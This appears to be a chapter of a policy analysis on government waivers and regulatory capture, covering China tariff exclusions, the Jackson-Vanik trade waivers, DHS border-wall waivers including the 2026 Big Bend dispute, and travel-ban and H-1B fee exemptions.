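So far the evidence of partisan favoritism comes from one administration. If officials were rewarding donors for loyalty, contributions to Democrats should have helped companies win exclusions under President Biden. Fotak and colleagues wrote in a summary of the research for the Cato Institute that they were only beginning to obtain data on his administration's decisions, which were relatively few.

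### The exclusions that survived

Exclusions from the China tariffs were originally valid for 12 to 27 months, including a retroactive period for which importers could claim refunds. USTR declined to extend 75% of them, and most of the extensions it granted ended on December 31, 2020. It kept 99 exclusions for products related to COVID-19, such as protective equipment, until at least September 2021.

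USTR later reinstated some of the lapsed exclusions. Its list of notices shows that it extended reinstated exclusions in December 2022 and September 2023, with further extensions in December 2023 and May 2024. By late 2026, 178 remained. According to The Tribune's *US extends 178 China tariff exclusions to January 9* (2026), 164 of these came from earlier rounds of relief and 14 cover equipment for making solar products. Caixin's *美国延长178类中国产品关税豁免 涉及电子元件、医疗用品等* (2026) mentions electronic components and medical supplies among the goods, which would otherwise face tariffs of 7.5% to 25%.

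These exclusions were originally due to expire on May 31, 2025 (Great Lakes Customs Law, *USTR Extends Section 301 Exclusions to November 9, 2026*, 2025). USTR extended them to August 31, and then three more times.

| Decision | New last day | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | November 29, 2025 | Public comments and a four-year review of the tariffs |
| November 2025 | November 9, 2026 | Trade deal with China, public comments and the president's direction |
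| November 2026 | January 9, 2027 | Discussions with China, along with earlier comments and official advice |

USTR drew on comments about the products and the tariffs when it extended the exclusions in August 2025, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Continues Extension of Limited Product Exclusions for China Section 301 Tariffs* (2025). Three months later, USTR (2025) linked the next extension to the agreement between Trump and Xi Jinping. The agreement had called for that extension, according to a circular from the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department. China in turn agreed to keep its own exclusions for American goods through the end of 2026.

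By November 2026 the exclusions had become part of a diplomatic bargain. USTR extended all 178 together that month, "in light of ongoing discussions with China". Newsroom America's *USTR Pushes Three Section 301 Deadlines Into 2027* (2026) points out that they now expire one day before the trade truce is due to end. An importer of medical parts could therefore lose its exclusion because of a dispute over soybeans or rare earths, even if it still had no other supplier.

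The long duration of some exclusions is weak evidence of capture. Importers probably lobbied to keep them, but the US and Chinese governments also had reason to preserve them while they negotiated. The number of exclusions fell sharply after 2020, and only a few were added later, such as those for solar equipment.

By 2025, companies with new problems could no longer request exclusions, according to Great Lakes Customs Law. Anyone may import the products already on the list without the extra duty, but this favors companies whose needs resemble those that USTR recognized years ago.

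### From exclusions to private deals

The steel and aluminum program ended more abruptly. On February 10, 2025, Trump ordered Commerce to stop considering new exclusion requests and renewing exclusions. Those already in force continued until they expired or the importer had used up the approved quantity. General exclusions, which any importer could use, ended on March 12.

Trump's proclamations created a new process that let domestic producers ask Commerce to extend the tariffs to more products containing steel or aluminum. Mills that had spent years objecting to other companies' exclusions could now request wider tariffs. Commerce added 407 product categories in August 2025, when companies that bought the metal had already lost their main way to seek relief.

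In other industries, individual companies began to negotiate exemptions from section 232 tariffs. Pfizer announced in September 2025 that it would have a three-year grace period from tariffs on medicines, provided it invested more in American manufacturing. It also agreed to reduce some of its US drug prices. AstraZeneca made a similar deal the following month.

These agreements look more like extraction than capture, because the government threatened a tariff and then obtained concessions for not applying it. The public may still benefit from cheaper medicines and new factories. But such agreements are only available to companies with something the president wants. A small manufacturer could once apply for an exclusion by explaining that no American mill made the steel it needed, but it has little to offer in this kind of negotiation.

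The change also makes favoritism harder to study. Fotak and colleagues could compare winners with losers because both had filed public requests under the same criteria. Pfizer and AstraZeneca announced their successes themselves, while a company that sought the same terms and failed would have no reason to say so.

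## Annual trade waivers for China, from 1980 to permanent status

USTR granted its tariff exclusions one product at a time. Decades earlier, a single waiver had determined the tariff on nearly everything China sold to the United States. The waiver required annual renewal, and presidents renewed it every year from 1980 to 2001.

### The Jackson-Vanik amendment

The United States charges most countries the same low tariffs, known as most-favored-nation rates (called normal trade relations in US law since 1998). In 1951 Congress told the president to withdraw these rates from the Soviet bloc, and China lost them that September. Its goods then faced the much higher rates of the Tariff Act of 1930.

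In August 1972 the Soviet Union began charging emigrants for their state-funded education. The fee could reach tens of thousands of dollars and fell mainly on Jews who wanted to leave for Israel or the United States. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with what became Section 402 of the Trade Act of 1974. Pregelj (2005) reports in *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* that the Soviet Union had stopped charging the fee by the end of 1972 but still refused to accept normal tariffs on the amendment's terms.

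Section 402 denies normal tariffs to a "nonmarket economy" (in practice, a communist country) that stops its citizens from emigrating or charges them more than a nominal tax to leave. The president can restore normal tariffs by reporting that the country complies or by waiving the condition. The country also needs a trade agreement that Congress has approved. Presidents always used the waiver for China.

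To grant a waiver under the U.S. Code's *Freedom of emigration in East-West trade*, the president must determine that it "will substantially promote the objectives of this section" and must have received assurances that the country's practices will lead substantially toward free emigration. This test is narrower than a national-interest determination because it specifies a purpose, but the determination is a prediction, so it was hard to disprove when the president made it. When President Reagan renewed the status of China, Romania and Hungary in 1987, a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1987) said renewal would serve America's "economic and foreign policy interests", which is a much broader test.

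### Why renewal was the default

The authority for each waiver ran out in early July unless the president extended it. Since 1990, the yearly procedure has been as follows:

- By June 3, the president recommends another 12 months and gives Congress his reasons.
- The waiver then continues automatically, unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval and sends it to him by August 31.
- If he vetoes the resolution, both houses must override him by that date or within 15 working days of receiving the veto, whichever is later.

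Opponents could get Congress to consider a resolution against the waiver, because a committee had only 30 days to report it and each house could debate it for no more than 20 hours. But the resolution also needed the signature of the president, who had just recommended extending the waiver. Opponents therefore needed two thirds of both houses to override a veto, and if every senator voted, 34 could preserve the waiver.

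Originally, either house of Congress could end a waiver by majority vote, but the Supreme Court invalidated such vetoes in 1983. Congress replaced them with the joint resolution in 1990, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code. The House voted to end China's waiver in 1990, 1991 and 1992. Any of those votes could have ended it under the original rule, though some members may have voted yes only because they knew the Senate or the president would block the measure.

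### Tiananmen and two vetoes

Normal tariffs for China took effect on February 1, 1980, and renewal was almost automatic for the rest of the decade. The 1989 renewal went through despite the killings around Tiananmen Square on June 4. President George H. W. Bush had recommended it days earlier, and nobody in Congress introduced a resolution against it.

That changed in 1990. The House votes below come from two Congressional Research Service reports by Dumbaugh, *China's Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status* (1998) and *Voting on NTR for China Again in 2001, and Past Congressional Decisions* (2001).

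| Year | Votes to end China's status | Votes to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 247 | 174 |
| 1991 | 223 | 204 |
| 1992 | 258 | 135 |
| 1993 | 105 | 318 |
| 1994 | 75 | 356 |
| 1995 | 107 | 321 (to set the resolution aside) |
| 1996 | 141 | 286 |
| 1997 | 173 | 259 |
| 1998 | 166 | 264 |
| 1999 | 170 | 260 |
| 2000 | 147 | 281 |
| 2001 | 169 | 259 |

The Senate never passed a resolution of disapproval. Most critics in Congress wanted to keep normal tariffs but attach conditions, such as the release of political prisoners and limits on missile sales. Bush vetoed one such bill on March 2, 1992. The House voted 357–61 to override the veto, but the Senate's 60–38 vote was six short of the required two thirds.

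Congress tried again that summer with a bill that would have raised tariffs only on goods from state-owned companies. It was meant to answer the complaint that losing normal tariff rates would ruin China's private exporters. Bush vetoed the bill in September, and the Senate fell seven votes short of overriding him.

The threat still had some effect. In July 1991 Bush told a group of senators that he was addressing their concerns, and warned that conditions on China's status would make his efforts futile. His administration investigated unfair Chinese trade practices, seized illegally shipped textiles, and began supporting Taiwan's entry into the world trade system. Dumbaugh treats this as evidence that Congress could influence policy without passing a law.

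### Clinton's conditions

Bill Clinton had urged Bush to sign the second bill. On May 28, 1993, as president, he issued an executive order that made the 1994 renewal depend on China's compliance with an agreement on prison labor and on "overall significant progress" in human rights. The main sponsors of the earlier bills were satisfied and dropped their new ones.

A year later, Clinton said that China had not made overall significant progress in all the areas the order listed. He renewed its trade status anyway and stopped tying renewal to human rights. He banned imports of Chinese weapons and kept the 1989 sanctions, including a ban on satellite exports that presidents could waive separately.

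Clinton could drop these conditions because he had imposed them himself. The vetoed bills would have required him to certify "significant progress" before renewing the waiver. That wording would have left him some room, but he would have struggled to certify such progress after that admission.

### How Romania lost its status

Romania received the first Jackson-Vanik waiver in April 1975. In 1987 both houses of Congress voted to suspend its trade status for six months because of its human rights record. The Senate then voted 53–44 against softening the suspension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Refuses to Ease Curbs on Romanian Trade*. The administration objected that suspension would weaken its leverage over Romania and hurt families still hoping to leave.

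Reagan renewed the waiver that June, but in February 1988 Romania announced it no longer wanted normal tariffs on the amendment's terms. It gave no public reason, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Romania Won't Seek MFN Status but Says Emigration to Continue*. US officials attributed the decision to American criticism and the threats from Congress. The waiver expired that July, and duties on Romanian goods rose from 3% or 4% to as much as 40%, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported.

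Romania gave up its status before Congress could take it away. Strictly speaking, the refusal came later, in September 1992, when the House declined to restore normal tariffs. President Bush had issued a new waiver in August 1991, but Romania also needed a new trade agreement. Romania did not get normal tariffs back until November 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Normal-Trade-Relations (Most-Favored-Nation) Policy of the United States*.

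The House could block the restoration of Romania's trade status because Congress had to approve it, whereas China kept its status unless Congress voted to end it and could override a veto. Romania also had less trade to lose, so fewer American companies had a reason to defend its status.

### The vote for permanence

By 2000 China was negotiating its entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members must give one another normal tariff rates unconditionally. If the United States had kept the yearly waiver, it would probably have had to declare that WTO agreements did not apply between the two countries. American exporters would then have missed many of the benefits China had promised in a November 1999 agreement.

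The House approved permanent normal tariffs on May 24, 2000, by 237–197, and the Senate followed on September 19, by 83–15. Clinton signed the law on October 10. To win votes, its supporters had added protection against surges of Chinese imports and a commission to monitor human rights. George W. Bush still had to renew the waiver in June 2001, because permanent status depended on China joining the WTO and did not take effect until January 2002.

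In May 2000, the House approved permanent normal trade status for China, with 197 members opposed. In July, only 147 members voted to end that status for the coming year, so at least 50 of the 197 did not support doing so. Many of them probably wanted to keep the yearly threat of ending it.

### Business lobbying and its rivals

Companies had much to lose if China lost normal trade status. The Congressional Research Service's *Most-Favored-Nation Status of the People's Republic of China* calculates that the average tariff on Chinese goods in 2000 was 3.8% and would have been about 45% without that status. The tariff on toys would have risen from zero to 70%. American exporters of grain, aircraft and power machinery also feared Chinese retaliation.

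The clearest argument that lobbying was the cause concerns Clinton's 1994 decision to stop tying the waiver to human rights. The sociologist Ho-fung Hung argues in *Clash of Empires* (2022) that Beijing recruited American companies by promising access to its market, and that these companies then pressed Clinton to drop his conditions. If so, a foreign government that benefited from the waiver helped create the lobby that defended it. Clinton's explanation was that the link to human rights had outlived its usefulness.

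Presidents also had strategic reasons to renew the waivers. China was a counterweight to the Soviet Union in the 1980s, and in 1990 it chose not to block UN votes on Iraq. Secretary of State James Baker argued in 1991 that denying normal tariffs would "dismantle our leverage". Opponents believed the leverage came from threatening to deny them. Representative Pete Stark reminded the House that China had refused to deal with intellectual property until it faced trade sanctions, according to the Congressional Record (1996).

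Lobbying is more likely to have decided the House vote in 2000 than the Senate vote. The bill would have failed if 20 of its 237 supporters in the House had switched sides, whereas the Senate margin was overwhelming. But the WTO agreement gave House members a reason to vote yes apart from lobbying, and unions lobbied hard against the bill.

This benefit was also unusual by Stigler's standards. Every importer could use the normal tariffs, so no company gained an advantage over a rival that also bought from China. The companies most likely to lose were American manufacturers that competed with Chinese goods.

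### What changed when the threat ended

Permanent status did not lower the existing tariffs on Chinese goods, but it removed the risk that they would jump. Two well-known studies find that removing this risk mattered a great deal.

*The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (Justin Pierce and Peter Schott, 2016) measured how far each industry's tariff would have risen if China had lost its status. The tariff on silk blouses would have risen by about 58 percentage points, from 7.1% to 65%, while the tariff on some leather shoes would have risen by only 10. The paper compared employment in industries facing large and small potential increases, before and after China's status became permanent. Most of the variation in these increases came from rates Congress had set in 1930, so lobbying in the 1990s cannot easily explain it.

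An industry at the 75th percentile of the gap lost about 8% more of its employment than one at the 25th. Imports from China also grew faster in industries with larger gaps. Pierce and Schott found no similar pattern in the European Union, where policy toward China had not changed. Their method compares industries with one another, so it cannot by itself show how many jobs the country lost because of the law.

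Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, explain why a threat that Congress never carried out could hold back trade. An exporter has to spend money to enter the American market and cannot recover it if tariffs suddenly rise, so it may wait. Using a model of this decision, they estimated that ending the threat accounted for more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005. American consumers gained as much as they would have from a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points.

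Other economists dispute how much of the boom came from the end of the threat. China cut its own tariffs when it joined the WTO, which made imported parts cheaper for its factories. In *How Did China's WTO Entry Benefit U.S. Consumers?* (2017), Mary Amiti, Mi Dai and colleagues estimate that those cuts account for at least two thirds of the fall in US manufactured goods prices caused by China's entry.

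George Alessandria and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, concluding that much of the growth after 2001 was a delayed response to earlier reforms and that the risk of losing normal tariffs had changed little since the late 1990s. The products with the largest gaps were also those whose tariffs had fallen furthest in 1980, and exporters can take many years to respond. The lopsided House votes of the late 1990s fit this view, though even a small risk could deter a company from making an expensive investment.

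If Handley and Limão are right, the waiver's yearly expiry restrained trade even though every president renewed it. A short waiver term can discourage the investments that later make relief hard to withdraw. That helps a legislature that wants relief to stay limited, but it imposes costs on companies and consumers when the relief is meant to last.

Permanent status turned a yearly waiver into an exemption with no end date. The president no longer has to justify it each June, and Congress can revoke it only by passing a new law. Members of the current Congress have introduced bills to revoke it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

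## The power to waive laws for border barriers

Congress set a narrow test for China's trade waiver and required presidents to renew it every year. In 2005 it gave the secretary of homeland security a much broader power, with no end date, to waive any law that would slow the construction of border barriers. Companies don't apply for these waivers, because the secretary grants them to the Department of Homeland Security itself.

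### From two laws to all of them

The power comes from Section 102(c) of the Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act of 1996. Section 102 requires the government to build barriers and roads "to deter illegal crossings in areas of high illegal entry". In the original version, Congress waived the Endangered Species Act and the National Environmental Policy Act to the extent that the attorney general found this necessary for building quickly. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before starting it.

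Congress later moved responsibility for the border to the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), then rewrote the waiver in the REAL ID Act of 2005.

| | 1996 version | 2005 version |
|---|---|---|
| Laws covered | Two environmental laws | "All legal requirements" |
| Who decides | Attorney general | Secretary of homeland security |
| Test | Necessary for expeditious construction | The same, but in the secretary's "sole discretion" |
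| Claims a court may hear | No special limit | Only that the waiver violates the Constitution |
| Deadline for suing | No special limit | 60 days |
| Appeal | The usual courts | Only the Supreme Court, if it chooses to take the case |

The purpose stayed the same, but the secretary could now set aside any law, and hardly anyone could challenge his judgment. The "biggest waiver" that Barron and Rakoff imagined would also let an official waive other statutes. Section 102(c) is narrower because it covers only one kind of project and the secretary must at least declare that the waiver is necessary.

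The 2005 provision was partly about a 14-mile fence near San Diego, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Immigration*. California's coastal commission had objected to part of that fence under a coastal protection law that the 1996 waiver did not cover. Congress could have added only that law to the waiver, but it extended the waiver to every law.

An article from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, criticizes Congress for passing the provision "without debate and without any hearings" in a bill to fund the war on terrorism. The criticism may be a little unfair, since the House had already passed a version of the REAL ID Act as a separate bill.

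### Who has used it

Ohio State University's *DHS waivers* lists every waiver published in the Federal Register from 2005 to October 2023. The last row of the table below comes from later notices and is a minimum, because it leaves out corrections and anything published before October 2025.

| Administration | Waivers | Miles, counting overlaps | Laws set aside per waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 5 | 645 | 8 to 37 |
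| Obama | 0 | 0 | None |
| Trump, first term | 27 | 1,031 | 11 to 42 |
| Biden | 1 | About 20 | 26 |
| Trump, October 2025 to July 2026 | At least 20 | Over 300 in one sector alone | 28 in the first Big Bend waiver |

The first waiver, in September 2005, covered 14 miles at San Diego and set aside eight laws. In April 2008 Secretary Michael Chertoff issued two more. One covered 560 miles in scattered stretches from California to Texas and set aside 37 laws, and the other covered 21 miles in Hidalgo County, Texas. Congress had by then ordered at least 700 miles of fencing, so Chertoff was using the power to carry out a much larger project than the one that had prompted it.

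By October 2023, the waivers had covered about 933 miles of the border with Mexico at least once, nearly half its length. Two acting secretaries, Kevin McAleenan and Chad Wolf, issued 21 of the 27 waivers in Trump's first term. Ohio State notes that both men's appointments broke the federal law on filling vacancies, but that nobody had specifically nullified their waivers.

The waivers have also lasted. As of October 2023, DHS had withdrawn only one, which Wolf had issued in May 2020 for 75 miles in Webb and Zapata counties, Texas. The Biden administration rescinded it in June 2023 to avoid a lawsuit over its validity. The others stayed in force, even where the administration had stopped building.

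### A waiver from an administration that opposed the wall

On October 5, 2023, Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas waived requirements under 26 laws to build about 20 miles of barrier in the Rio Grande Valley. He said the same day that a "border wall is not the answer" and that the law left him no choice about the money. In 2019 Congress had set aside $1.375 billion that DHS could spend only on fencing in that area. About $190 million remained, which DHS had to commit by September 30, 2023.

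The Congressional Research Service's *Barriers Along the U.S. Border* (2023) supports him on the funding question. An agency cannot refuse to commit funds because it disagrees with their purpose, although DHS might have been able to spend some of the money on things like lighting for existing fences.

But the requirement to spend the money did not force Mayorkas to waive the laws. DHS had already met the deadline by awarding the construction contract on September 28, a week before the waiver, and it had until September 30, 2028, to pay for the work. In 2021, the department had said it intended to do standard environmental planning for projects paid for with this money. Mayorkas did have practical reasons to choose a waiver, since full compliance with the 26 laws might have taken years and led to lawsuits.

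### The expansion since 2025

The American Immigration Lawyers Association's *DHS Issues Nine Waivers for Border Wall* (2025) shows that DHS published nine waiver notices on October 15, 2025, one for each Border Patrol sector on the southwest border. Earlier waivers had usually named particular stretches of land. In the San Diego notice, Secretary Kristi Noem declared the entire sector an area of high illegal entry. She wrote that DHS had "delivered the most secure border in history", and also that there was an "acute and immediate need" for more barriers.

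The biggest dispute concerns the Big Bend Sector in west Texas, which contains a national park. DHS issued waivers there in February, May and July 2026. In *Application for a Stay of the Injunction*, Sauer (2026), the government's chief lawyer before the Supreme Court, puts the planned walls and roads at over 300 miles. The first waiver set aside 28 legal requirements, and DHS amended it in July to add more, according to AILA's *DHS Notice of Determination of Waiver for Construction of Border Wall* (2026). The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Waives Environmental Laws to Blast Border Barriers, Roads* (2026) calls this the first time the government has waived a broad set of environmental laws inside a national park. The center is suing over the waivers.

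The July waiver covers the area from Big Bend to Lake Amistad but does not specify what DHS will build where, according to Texas Public Radio's *DHS waives environmental laws for border barriers and roads from Big Bend* (2026). Customs and Border Protection, the DHS agency in charge of construction, said it did not plan a 30-foot wall inside the national park and described vehicle barriers, surveillance equipment and patrol roads there, but its maps and descriptions have changed repeatedly. It is hard to see how the secretary could know which laws would delay a project his department had not finished planning.

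### Why nearly every lawsuit has failed

Challengers have argued that Section 102(c) gives the secretary Congress's power to make law, that a waiver amounts to repealing a statute without a vote, and that waivers intrude on the states. By October 2023, every constitutional challenge had failed, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Some plaintiffs argued instead that a secretary had plainly exceeded the authority the statute grants. The federal appeals court in Washington was willing to hear such claims despite the limits on review, but no plaintiff had won one. In one case, challengers said the waiver power covered only the fencing that Congress had specifically required. The judge found the government's broader reading plausible and deferred to it, as the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Decision May Help Pave the Way* explains. The waiver therefore covered every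 barrier that Section 102 permits, including those Congress had not required.

The challenge in the Big Bend case briefly succeeded. On October 2, 2026, Judge Kathleen Cardone blocked the waivers and stopped construction. She relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize an agency to decide matters of great importance. Big Bend makes up about a quarter of the border but accounted for less than 3% of apprehensions, roughly an eighth of the border's average per mile. She reasoned that if Big Bend is an area of high illegal entry, then "so is every other sector," and the waiver power would cover the whole border. The Post Millennial's *SCOTUS allows Big Bend border wall to go ahead* (2026) quotes the passage.

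DHS had cited more than 89,000 apprehensions in Big Bend over five fiscal years, but it counted over 922,000 in the San Diego Sector in slightly less time. The Big Bend total also obscures a decline to 3,096 Border Patrol apprehensions in fiscal 2025, 74% fewer than two years earlier. Sauer's best reply was that past crossings are a poor guide to future ones, since smugglers would move to a 300-mile gap as the government closed other routes. That is a sensible reason to build in a quiet area, but it does not fit well with a statute that refers to high illegal entry.

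The Supreme Court suspended Cardone's order on November 9 while the government seeks full review, without deciding whether Big Bend met the statutory test. The majority in *Mullin v. Friends of the Ruidosa Church* (2026) wrote that the challengers were accusing the secretary of exceeding his statutory authority, which is not a constitutional claim even if it is labeled as one. It concluded that the government was therefore "exceedingly likely" to show that Cardone had no jurisdiction.

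Only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have left the order in place, and she gave no reasons. As a district judge, she had ruled in *Center for Biological Diversity v. McAleenan* that courts could not hear nonconstitutional challenges to these waivers.

If the majority's reasoning holds, the words "high illegal entry" limit the secretary only as far as he chooses. A Big Bend resident with proof that hardly anyone crosses there could still lose, because no court could consider the evidence. The decision also makes it harder for plaintiffs to argue, as some did in Washington, that a secretary has obviously exceeded the statute.

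### When the waived laws govern contracts

Most of the laws that secretaries have waived protect land, wildlife, historic sites or the people who live near the border. In February 2020 Wolf instead waived federal contracting rules. Companies could gain directly from this waiver because those rules determine which of them gets the work. DHS reissued the waiver that May to correct omissions, and the corrected version covered about 237 miles and 11 laws.

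Noem's San Diego notice shows how far a contracting waiver can go. The Department of Homeland Security's *Determination Pursuant to Section 102* (2025) sets aside these protections, among others, for all contracts needed to build barriers in that sector:

- the requirement of full and open competition
- rules that reserve some work for small businesses
- the automatic pause that can follow when a losing bidder protests to the Government Accountability Office
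- a court's power to halt a contract while it hears a bidder's case, where this would interfere with fast construction

A losing bidder can still complain, but it can no longer count on stopping the work, so another company may have built the wall by the time the complaint succeeds.

A contracting waiver can help one contractor at the expense of another, whereas an environmental waiver helps whichever contractor gets the job. Contracting waivers are therefore much closer to the favors that Stigler described. They also make favoritism harder to detect. The San Diego notice, for example, waives the statute that requires officials to justify in writing a decision to limit competition, and that justification is the first document an auditor would want.

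By May 11, 2026, Customs and Border Protection had given Southwest Valley Constructors a $1.7 billion contract for the Big Bend region, and it soon awarded another $2.6 billion for the canyons downstream. These figures come from the National Parks Traveler, as cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *DHS allegedly waived environmental laws including, the Endangered Species Act*. The government also chose Parsons, a security construction company, to oversee the Big Bend project, according to KSAT's *‘Big Bend is no place for a border wall’* (2026).

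Laiken Jordahl of the Center for Biological Diversity said that only "billionaire contractors" benefited. Contractors clearly do benefit, but a large award does not prove that a company influenced the waiver or even that it faced no competition. Useful evidence for both the 2020 and later awards would be the number of bidders, the price per mile compared with similar work under the normal rules, and any contact between the winners and the officials who drafted the waivers.

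### What Congress knew

The government argues that Congress wanted speed and wrote the law accordingly. Congress named the goal of "expeditious construction" in 1996 and kept it in 2005. The Supreme Court found that the statute shows a "clear preference" for building quickly over avoiding the environmental harms that the Big Bend plaintiffs described. The statute's phrase "all legal requirements" is also very plain.

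Congress amended Section 102 in 2006 and again in December 2007 but left the waiver power unchanged both times. By the second amendment, Chertoff had issued three waivers covering only 64 miles in total, and the 560-mile waiver came four months after that last amendment. But the 2007 amendment also required 700 miles of fencing, so legislators had little reason to expect the waivers to stay small.

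This is a good answer to the complaint that secretaries took a power Congress never meant to give, but it is less convincing for Big Bend, because Congress also wrote "areas of high illegal entry" and presumably intended that phrase to have some effect. A later Congress also cannot easily correct a secretary, because a president who wants the barriers would veto the bill.

### Growth without an industry

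The executive branch has benefited most from these waivers. DHS wants to build barriers and can itself waive the laws in its way. The agencies that administer those laws have no say in the decision, whereas under the SANDBOX Act they could at least refuse a waiver initially. The waivers harm landowners, conservation groups and border towns, which have little to offer the secretary in return for restraint.

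Construction companies may have encouraged some of this, particularly the contracting waivers, but their influence isn't needed to explain the rest. Congress widened the power so that a delayed fence could be finished, and later secretaries, including one who did not want a wall, found it easier to use the power than to work without it. Without an industry behind the change, the case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, and limits on lobbying would have done little to restrain the power.

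## Entry waivers: the travel ban, the H-1B fee and rural doctors

DHS grants the border-barrier waivers to itself. Immigration law also has waivers for people it would otherwise bar from the country, and employers often want these as much as the applicants do. Some are nearly impossible to get, but foreign doctors have been getting another kind for three decades.

### The waiver in the 2017 travel ban

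On September 24, 2017, President Trump signed his third travel ban, Proclamation 9645, which restricted entry from Chad, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Somalia, Syria, Venezuela and Yemen. He relied on section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which lets a president suspend the entry of foreigners when he finds that their entry would harm US interests.

A consular or border officer could waive the ban for an applicant who showed that:

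- refusal would cause the applicant undue hardship
- entry would not threaten national security or public safety
- entry would be in the national interest

The proclamation gave examples of people who might deserve a waiver, such as a child who needed urgent medical care or someone with "significant business or professional obligations" in the United States. Employers could cite the business example, but an applicant who fit it still had no right to a waiver. Applicants had no separate form to file, and nobody published the decisions, so outsiders could see far less of the waiver process than of tariff exclusions.

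The ban took full effect on December 8, 2017. In the first month, the State Department approved waivers for two of 6,555 eligible applicants. The government told the Supreme Court that the total had reached 430 after about four months. According to department data that Reuters reported in April 2019, the department approved waivers for about 6% of applicants over the first 11 months.

The early figures understate how many waivers were eventually granted, partly because security checks took time. Even the 6% figure does not prove that the waiver was a sham, since some applicants would have failed a fair test. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many people met all three conditions and still did not receive a waiver.

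### Trump v. Hawaii

Hawaii and other challengers argued that the travel ban was a disguised ban on Muslims. The Supreme Court upheld it 5–4 on June 26, 2018. Chief Justice John Roberts applied rational basis review, a lenient test that asks whether a policy could reasonably serve a legitimate purpose. He pointed to three features that supported the government's security rationale: the government had dropped three Muslim-majority countries from the restrictions, exempted several categories of travelers, and created a waiver program open to everyone the ban covered.

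Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, reasoned that the security rationale was more believable if officials were really granting waivers, and much less so if they were refusing Muslims who met the conditions. He thought 430 waivers was a tiny number compared with the students, patients and relatives who had come from these countries before the ban.

He also described a girl in Yemen with cerebral palsy whose family had received a form denying her a waiver. After a brief to the Court publicized her case, a consular officer told the family that a supervisor had approved a waiver. In another lawsuit, a consular official had sworn that officers had no real discretion and that the waiver process was "window dressing".

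Breyer would have sent the case back to a lower court to examine the evidence. Roberts dismissed that evidence in a footnote as "selective statistics, anecdotal evidence, and a declaration from unrelated litigation" and doubted that such an inquiry belonged in rational basis review.

I think Breyer asked the better question, though he had too little evidence to answer it, which is why he wanted more. Under the majority's approach, a waiver clause can help a restriction survive in court even if few people get waivers. A president therefore has a good reason to include a waiver clause but much less reason to grant waivers. This has little to do with capture by industry, since the executive was the main beneficiary of the clause and nearly 100 technology companies had opposed the first travel ban in court in 2017.

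President Biden revoked the ban on January 20, 2021, which also ended the need for its waivers.

### A $100,000 payment for new H-1B workers

Trump used section 212(f) again on September 19, 2025, this time to restrict the entry of workers whom American employers wanted to hire. The H-1B visa lets employers hire college-educated foreigners for specialized jobs. Congress caps new visas at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, but universities and some nonprofit employers are exempt.

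Proclamation 10973 barred new H-1B workers from entering for 12 months unless the employer paid $100,000, compared with usual fees of $2,000 to $5,000. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) accused employers of using the program to replace Americans with cheaper labor.

The secretary of homeland security could exempt one worker, everyone at a company or everyone in an industry, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee*. The secretary had only to determine that hiring them was in the national interest and posed no threat to US security or welfare. A company planning to bring 500 workers from abroad would save $50 million from one exemption, while its competitors still paid the fee. The State Department issues the visas but leaves all exceptions to DHS, as the department's page *Restriction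 on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* explains.

At first, a White House spokesperson said that exemptions from the fee "can include physicians and medical residents", according to Bloomberg's *White House Says Doctors May Win Reprieve From H-1B Visa Fee*. A month later US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency that decides visa petitions, said that the department would grant exceptions only in "extraordinarily rare circumstances" (Nixon Peabody's *USCIS clarifies 100k fee for certain H-1B visa petitions* (2025) quotes the guidance). An employer now also had to show that no American was available for the job and that paying the fee would significantly undermine US interests.

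The same guidance exempted most workers who were already in the United States and changed to H-1B status there. A technology company could hire a foreign graduate of an American university without paying the fee, while a hospital that recruited a surgeon from abroad owed $100,000. This exemption was probably worth far more to employers than the waiver. It has an ordinary legal explanation, since the proclamation restricts entry and these workers had already entered.

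### Requests for exemptions

Amazon, Tata Consultancy Services, Microsoft, Meta and Apple are among the companies with the most H-1B workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-1B visa fee upheld by federal judge* (2025). The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked the administration to rescind the fee and then sued, and the Association of American Universities joined the case. DHS has not published a list of exemption requests, so outsiders cannot tell which technology companies made them.

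Health care groups asked for exemptions more openly. The American Medical Association and more than 50 other medical societies urged DHS to exempt foreign physicians from the $100,000 H-1B fee. In February 2026, 100 members of Congress from both parties requested a similar exemption for health care workers, and the American Hospital Association supported them (Financial Express' *US hospitals warn of staffing crisis as $100K H-1B fee kicks in*). They argued that hospitals in rural and poor urban areas would otherwise leave jobs unfilled.

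None of this produced a known exemption. Greenspan (2026), in *Healthcare Sector Pushes For H-1B Exemptions*, knew of none in health care by late February. In March, Dickinson Wright's *H-1B Proclamation ‘Fee’ and Extreme Vetting Fallout* said that DHS had granted no national interest exceptions. Some employers withdrew job offers because they could neither pay the fee nor get an exception.

At a Senate hearing in June, Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, said a hospital in the remote town of Presque Isle had paid the full H-1B fee to recruit a surgeon. She asked for an exemption for communities that could prove they had no doctor available. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, offered to look for a flexible solution case by case, according to PTI's *Over 2 Lakh Applicants Paid 100,000 Dollars For H-1B visas* (2026).

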